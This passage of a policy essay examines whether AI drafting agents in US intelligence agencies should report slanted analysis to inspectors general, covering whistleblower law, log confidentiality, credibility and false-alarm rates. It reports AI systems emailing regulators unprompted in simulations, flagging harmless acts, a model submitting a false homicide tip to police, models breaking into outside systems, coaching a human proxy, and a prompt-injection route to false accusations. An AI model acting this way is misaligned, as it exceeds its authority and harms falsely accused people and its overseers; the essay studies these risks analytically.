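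Congress is considering broader protection for people like this engineer. Three senators from each party introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. It would also cover reports of dangers to national security, which section 3234 doesn't list. Workers who won their cases could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would also prevent companies from using nondisclosure agreements to waive its protections.

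Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticize the phrase requiring a worker who reports a danger to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that the bill leaves out employees of independent testing organizations. In intelligence work, an outside evaluator might be the first to discover that an agency's AI agent had stopped flagging raised confidence levels. Section 3234 might cover that evaluator as a contractor's employee, but only if the testing organization had a suitable contract.

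The bill would protect people who report on AI, but it would not protect AI systems that make reports themselves. In the U.S. Congress text, a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues would replace "individual" with "person" so that organizations could qualify. That change might protect the vendor as a company, but probably not its software.

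Neither bill appears to have left committee. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the Senate bill with the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the House bill with the Committee on Education and Workforce. The proposal got a better chance of passing in June 2026, when Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate version was still the text from the armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Like section 306, the language will lapse on 3 January unless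 Congress adopts it first.

### Confidentiality and the session log

A complainant's best protection is often that the official doesn't know who complained. The IC IG may not name an employee who has come forward unless the employee consents, disclosure is unavoidable in an investigation, or the Justice Department needs the name to decide whether to prosecute. DeVine adds that section 3033 requires the office to withhold the name from anyone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act.

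These rules bind the inspector general but not a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name some other way. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies may disclose from certain files about individuals, with exceptions, including one for Congress. Section 3234 doesn't list revealing someone's identity as a personnel action, though an employee might argue that exposure significantly changed their working conditions.

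A report sent by an AI system can lose its confidentiality before the inspector general opens it. The agency's administrators can see which session sent the alert, whose account was logged in and what everyone typed. If only one analyst was working on the assessment that afternoon, the session number alone identifies them. The official can therefore find out who was involved even if everyone in the inspector general's office follows the rules.

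Suppose a colleague joins the session to check a translation and types, "This makes the evidence look much stronger than it is." The colleague doesn't mean to complain and never contacts the inspector general, but the agent quotes the remark in its alert. Like an analyst who never complained, the colleague may have no right to confidentiality. Section 3234 may not apply either, because an AI agent isn't on its list of people who can receive a protected disclosure. If the official punishes the colleague for the remark, the colleague's strongest argument may be that protection extends to employees whom managers mistake for whistleblowers.

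The analyst who adopts a warning can reduce this risk by asking the inspector general to keep the colleague's name out of requests to the agency. For an approved alert function, the agency could replace names with codes and let only a designated investigator match them to people, although this would hide little in a team of three. The agency could also record who opens a session's log after an alert. An official who had looked up the colleague two days before transferring them would then have to explain the timing.

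### Should the law protect the reporting function?

Congress could protect the agent's ability to report without treating the agent as a whistleblower. Reprisal laws exist partly to be fair to employees and partly to keep information flowing to people who can act on it. An official who disables the agent's alert function interrupts that flow, just as one who fires an analyst does, and the software can't resign, hire a lawyer or tell a committee what happened.

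Environmental law already does something similar. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly tamper with a pollution monitor that the act requires. Congress did this because it wanted the readings and knew that factory managers would sometimes want to prevent them, not because the monitor has rights. If Congress required agencies to run an alert function for slanted analysis, it could likewise punish an official who knowingly disabled the function to hide an edit.

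The comparison is weaker on what counts as tampering. A pollution monitor measures a defined quantity, and an inspector can test it against a known sample. An agent that judges whether an edit misleads readers will need frequent changes, many to reduce false alarms. Nearly every change would follow some alert, so an official who made one for an innocent reason could easily look guilty. Engineers might then leave a bad function alone to avoid an investigation, and analysts would learn to ignore its alerts.

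Security is a more serious objection. An agency must be able to stop an AI agent that is leaking compartmented material or that an intruder has manipulated, without waiting for an inspector general's permission. The White House's June memorandum requires AI used for national security to be controllable. A rule against shutting down or retraining an agent for reporting someone would protect even an agent that sent reports because it was faulty. It could also help a vendor keep a contract that the agency had good reason to end.

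A statute could avoid these objections by making changes to the agent visible rather than preventing them. It could let an agency switch the function off at once, provided that the agency preserved the log and the model version, recorded who gave the order and why, and told the inspector general within a few days. The statute could also bar an official named in an open alert from ordering the change, except in an emergency. An official could still invent a technical excuse, but it would be in writing, and the inspector general could check it against the preserved copy.

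## How credible a machine report would be, and what developers permit

A preserved alert is useful to an inspector general only if the office has some way to tell whether it is right. The 14-day deadline for deciding whether an employee's complaint "appears credible" doesn't apply to a machine report, but the office still has to decide whether the report is worth an investigator's time. The office could probably rely on an AI agent's account of what changed in a draft, because that is easy to check. It should rely much less on the agent's account of why someone made the change.

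### What would make a machine report credible

Section 3033 doesn't define "appears credible", so inspectors general have had to develop their own approach. In 2019, Michael Atkinson, then the IC IG, found the complaint about President Trump's phone call credible. The complainant hadn't heard the call, but other information Atkinson's office gathered supported the complaint. He saw some signs that the complainant favoured a rival candidate, but they didn't change his conclusion. Atkinson mainly judged the allegation rather than the person who made it. That approach helps machine reports, because the usual ways of assessing a witness, such as considering their reputation or what they stand to gain, don't work well on software.

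An inspector general would therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the agent. The best evidence is the draft before and after the edit, ideally taken from the agency's document system rather than the agent's message. In the running case, comparing the two versions would confirm the edit within minutes, and the agent's reliability would then hardly matter.

The investigator would also need the agent's instructions, both the standing ones that administrators wrote and whatever people typed during the session. If the analyst had told the agent an hour earlier to look for signs that the official was lying, the alert would really be the analyst's accusation, and the inspector general should ask the analyst about it.

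A stated level of confidence could help the office sort through hundreds of alerts, but only if the agent is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the alerts it marks as 80 percent likely turn out to be right. Current models can fall short. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was "poorly calibrated" about how novel ideas were and which technical details mattered. Checking an intelligence assessment is a different task, but it also requires judging which details matter.

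The agent should state its confidence in each claim separately. It could be nearly certain that the official removed the contrary report and fairly confident that readers would be misled, but it would have little basis for estimating its confidence in any claim about the official's motive. Leaving motive out would make the report more credible. The IC IG's office has rejected a human complaint that speculated about officials' motives, and an agent that has seen only the text knows even less about those motives than a colleague would.

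Finally, the office would want to know how often the agent had been wrong before. The agency could have experienced analysts doctor some of several hundred old assessments and edit others honestly, then count the agent's mistakes in telling them apart. The honest edits should include hard ones, such as removing a report because its source was a fabricator. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever it updated the model, because a new version may make different mistakes.

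Investigators could also run the preserved version of the model on the same draft 20 times. If it flagged the edit only three times, the original alert was close to a fluke. If it flagged the edit every time, that would be more reassuring, but a model can repeat the same mistake. For the same reason, alerts from ten sessions of one model shouldn't count as ten witnesses.

### Models that report misconduct in tests

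Most of the evidence on AI systems that report misconduct without being asked comes from simulations. Researchers invent an organization, fill its files with signs of wrongdoing and give the model a tool that appears to send email but doesn't deliver it to anyone.

The behaviour became widely known in May 2025, when Anthropic published its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4. In one simulation, the model worked for a drug company whose managers planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial. It tried to email the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. Anthropic found that Opus 4 often took such drastic steps if it had powerful tools, saw egregious wrongdoing and was told to take initiative. The company warned that the model could misfire if users gave it incomplete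 or misleading information.

In November 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues published *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a controlled study of when AI agents report misconduct. They staged a range of misconduct scenarios and varied the instructions, the task and the tools. Rates of reporting differed widely between families of models. Instructions that nudged the model to act morally raised the rates substantially. More complex tasks lowered them, and so did more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the model other obvious things to do. An agency could therefore reduce unexpected reports somewhat by giving its drafting agent a narrow job and a clear procedure. A report to an inspector general would also reflect the agent's settings as well as the official's conduct.

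Models also report things that aren't wrong. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the environment for another. When the company tested 14 models with 111 scenarios, some tried to report their organizations for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that the models were following the pattern of a scandal story more than weighing the harm. This is worrying for reports of slanted analysis, because honest and dishonest edits can look much the same on the page.

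Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, the model wrongly concluded that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee of $2, the model wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. It described the charges accurately, but they were not a crime because the business was still open.

Newer models still show some of this behaviour. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of reporting channels for AI systems inside AI companies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic wrote that whistleblowing arose only in scenarios where an organization was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic still called it "unintended behavior". If that result holds up, the model is more selective than the ones that objected to sugar. But slanted analysis would also look to an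 agent like deliberate concealment of something serious, whether or not the official had a good reason.

A model can also act through a person. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised concerns, but a fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected them after reviewing the evidence. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists "coaching a human proxy" among the failures it wants developers to be able to measure.

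Coaching of this kind would weaken the safeguard of having a human adopt the machine's report. An analyst who opens the draft's history and reads the deleted report has an independent basis for the complaint. But if the agent has spent an hour telling the analyst which facts matter and how to phrase them, the inspector general may be getting the machine's report under a human name. An investigator should ask the analyst what they checked for themselves.

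### Tests and real use

It is hard to know how far these results apply outside simulations, partly because models increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic's reviewers that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

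A model that recognizes a staged scandal might report it because the story seems to call for a whistleblower, or it might hold back because it has learned that its developer disapproves. Agrawal and colleagues found less test awareness in their scenarios than in earlier comparable work, so their results may be a somewhat better guide to how models behave in real use.

No developer appears to have documented a deployed model reporting, on its own initiative, its user's actual misconduct to an authority. Such reports may not happen, or the people involved may have had no reason to publicize them.

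### The false tip in Philadelphia

In at least one documented case, an AI system sent a false report to a real authority. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

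The tip came from an automated Anthropic test, not an attempt to report misconduct. In the test, the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. The company believes the model was only producing example content, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The case falls somewhere between a test and real use because the exercise was artificial but the website and the murder were real.

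The police didn't act on the tip because it went to spam. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) noted that they didn't explain why. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after it happened. The police said the company told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to rule out submitting forms. An agency that lists what its drafting agent may not do could easily forget to include an inspector general's hotline. Blocking the hotline's address on the network would be more reliable. After the incident, Anthropic stopped relying on instructions and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

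Nothing in the tip revealed that software had written it. An inspector general's office could face the same problem if an agent used an analyst's email account or an anonymous web form. The best protection is to check the content. A detective who compared the tip with the website would have noticed the missing description, and an investigator who checked a document's history would find that the edit described in an invented complaint never happened.

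Anthropic disclosed the false tip along with several other incidents. In others, Claude exploited a flaw in a server or worked around a restriction to get data it was supposed to pay for. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Still, the incidents show that a model can do things its developer never intended even when no one is trying to trick it.

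### What developers permit

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report people to outside authorities on their own initiative, though for somewhat different reasons.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's rule in *Claude's Constitution*, the document the company uses to train Claude's values. They accept that an AI system could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to an outside party without authorization, once it had exhausted the other options. For now, they want Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because they think its judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. They admit that this may require Claude to stay silent where an exemplary human professional would speak up.

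Claude can still object by raising its concerns in the conversation, suggesting an alternative, asking for authorization or declining to take part. It may also use a designated reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has approved it. In the running case, a model that followed the constitution could tell the analyst that "high confidence" misdescribes the evidence and refuse to make the change. It could use an alert function that the agency had approved, but it shouldn't email the IC IG's hotline just because it has the address.

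OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, reaches a similar result from a more general principle. In the versions published since September 2025, models may pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec. Its examples of goals a model must not adopt include acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. An approved alert function would be consistent with this rule, because sending the alert would be part of the model's assigned task. The Spec also normally ranks the instructions of an application's developer above those of its users, so an official who was only a user of the drafting agent shouldn't be able to persuade it not to send an alert that the agency had built in.

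Anthropic's rule depends on the current state of models and institutions, so a better track record for models or a proper channel for their reports could be a reason to change it. OpenAI's rule would apply even to a model with excellent judgment.

The rules for the government's versions of these models may differ. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has said some specialized models don't fully fit it. In June 2025, it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. OpenAI has also offered custom models to national security customers. Neither company appears to have published separate rules on reporting for these versions.

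Developers can change a model's limits for particular customers without building a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. An agency shouldn't assume that a model it runs on a classified network handles wrongdoing the way the public version does. It should ask the vendor, put the answer in the contract and test the model. Given the White House's demand for controllable AI, a government version would more likely be stricter about unauthorized reports than more permissive.

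In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic also advised customers against giving its models powerful tools in settings where they might see what a reasonable person could take for evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. An intelligence agency's drafting desk fits that description almost perfectly. The agency could respond by removing the agent's ability to send messages.

### How many reports would be false

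If slanting is rare, most of an agent's reports of it can be false even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for intelligence analysis.

Suppose an agency runs 100,000 drafting sessions, 100 of which involve slanting. If the agent detects 90 percent of those cases, it sends 90 true reports. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 sessions, it sends 999 false reports, and only about one report in 12 is true. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01 percent instead, it sends about ten false reports, and about nine in ten reports are true.

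If p is the share of sessions with real slanting, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When slanting is rare, most reports are true only if f is below about pd, or 0.09 percent in this example. Improving detection from 90 to 100 percent would add only ten true reports, so an agency should put most of its effort into reducing false alarms.

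The result is very sensitive to how common slanting is, and 100 cases in 100,000 sessions may be far too many.

| Real cases in 100,000 sessions | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 on average | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.9 on average | about 10 | 8% |

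With one real case, even the very accurate agent would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

Testers would also struggle to show that an agent was this accurate. If it raised no false alarms on 300 honest edits, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate was below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 honest edits without a false alarm. Testing on a few hundred old assessments would therefore expose a bad agent but couldn't establish that an agent was accurate enough.

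The IC IG's office couldn't keep up with the less accurate agent's reports. Its hotline handled 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026. If 1,000 analysts each ran five sessions a day, they would run 600,000 sessions in 120 working days, a little under six months. In that time the less accurate agent, with its 1 percent false-alarm rate, would send more than 6,500 reports, about 20 times the number of complaints. At half an hour each, reading them would take one person more than a year and a half. The agent with the 0.01 percent rate would send about 600, still nearly twice the number of complaints.

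These comparisons assume one report per session. One contested paragraph could set off an alert in every session that involved it, so the office would need to group alerts by document before counting them. Grouping them would reduce the caseload but would not make the alerts more accurate.

A second check would help a lot. If an independent reviewer confirmed 90 percent of the true reports and wrongly passed 1 percent of the false ones, the 1,089 reports in the first example would shrink to about 81 true and ten false. That result requires the reviewer's mistakes to be independent of the agent's. A second copy of the same model would probably be fooled by many of the same edits. A person, or at least a different model with access to the document's history, would be better.

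Anthropic used two stages in this way after several Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A broad filter can thus produce millions of flags for a handful of cases, although these flags weren't false accusations, because using the internet isn't misconduct.

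An earlier, narrower search found only three of the incidents because it left out some relevant transcripts. An agent that detects 90 percent of slanted edits in the sessions it checks will miss any made by telephone.

### Whether AI systems should have a reporting channel

Supporters of reporting channels for AI systems often begin with how much information the systems can see. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI agents inside AI companies will have access to files, messages and logs, while human staff may lose their detailed understanding of the work as AI takes over more of it. The same could happen in intelligence analysis. An agent that drafted an assessment from 200 reports might be the only reader of them all, and it would notice if the one report that supported the opposite conclusion had disappeared.

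But an agent that has read every document may still have missed the conversation in which a colleague explained that the source was lying. The essay recommends that the system investigate before it reports. In its example, an AI monitor notices that someone has removed three safety tests with the comment "remove flaky tests". The monitor finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files no report.

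This works when the explanation is in a system that the agent can search. In intelligence work, the explanation may be in a compartment the agent can't read, and giving it access to more compartments to check its suspicions would create new security problems. The agent could ask the official, but this might warn someone who was slanting the assessment. Often the best the agent can do is describe the edit and leave the question to someone who can inquire discreetly.

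Another argument for reporting channels is that an AI agent has no career to lose, so that risk wouldn't make it hesitate to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed people's career prospects in 43 to 57 percent of the cases. The sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it may not be typical, but an analyst deciding whether to report a superior would still find it discouraging.

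The risk of reprisal also discourages people from making unserious accusations. When an analyst accuses a senior official despite that risk, the inspector general has some reason to think the analyst is serious. An AI agent faces no such risk, but a false report from it still harms the official, whose promotion or clearance may stall during an inquiry. The agent's indifference to reprisal is therefore a reason to let it report, but also a reason to require more evidence when it does. The people around the agent are still at risk, since the vendor could lose its contract and superiors could punish the official who approved the alert function.

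A reporting channel would also be a target for manipulation. In a "prompt injection", someone plants text in a document so that an AI system will treat it as an instruction. A foreign intelligence service that knew how the drafting agent worked could pass such text to a US agency through a double agent. If the drafting agent then accused the best analyst on that state's weapons programme of slanting intelligence, the analyst might spend months under investigation. A jealous colleague could try something similar with a forged draft.

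An agency can make this much harder by using ordinary software to trigger the alerts, because a program that only compares confidence labels won't follow instructions hidden in a report. The program would miss subtler slanting, such as a misleading summary that leaves the label unchanged. For those cases, the agency could let the AI model flag edits to the analyst but not to the inspector general. The preserved log would also contain the planted text, which would help clear an innocent person.

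Analysts' mistrust may be the hardest objection to answer. If people think the drafting agent is an informant, they will stop trying out ideas on it and have their difficult arguments in the corridor. The agency would then lose both the frank discussion and the record of it. Agencies already log what analysts do on classified networks, as supporters can point out, but an analyst may feel differently about a program that evaluates each edit as it is made than about a log that somebody might read one day.

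Airlines have dealt with a similar problem. They analyse flight recorder data from routine flights to find risky flying, and pilots feared that managers would use the data to punish them. In the usual US arrangement, the airline removes the pilots' names, and only a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can contact the crew about an event. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the data for enforcement, except in cases of crimes and deliberate acts. An intelligence agency could send coded alerts to its analytic ombudsman first and let the ombudsman pass on only those that suggest deliberate distortion. Analysts who had only edited clumsily would then have less to fear. But this would be slower and would need an ombudsman whom the agency's leaders couldn't pressure.

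*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) suggests that the proper role for these systems is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing. That seems right for an intelligence agency. Auditors work within a scope set in advance, and a person signs the result. An alert function with a fixed trigger, a known error rate and a human reviewer could work the same way. The paper also asks who should be liable when a system wrongly sends information outside the proper channels. For an approved alert, the agency that set the scope would naturally be liable, and nobody would have to decide what the software meant to do.

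*AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether an AI system should contact an outside body when there is no approved channel, or when the official it would report controls the channel. At present, an agent working with compartmented intelligence should not. It might send secrets to someone who can't lawfully read them, based on a judgment that its own developer doesn't trust. This restriction will leave some real wrongdoing unreported, particularly where the analyst is afraid to speak or never sees the warning.
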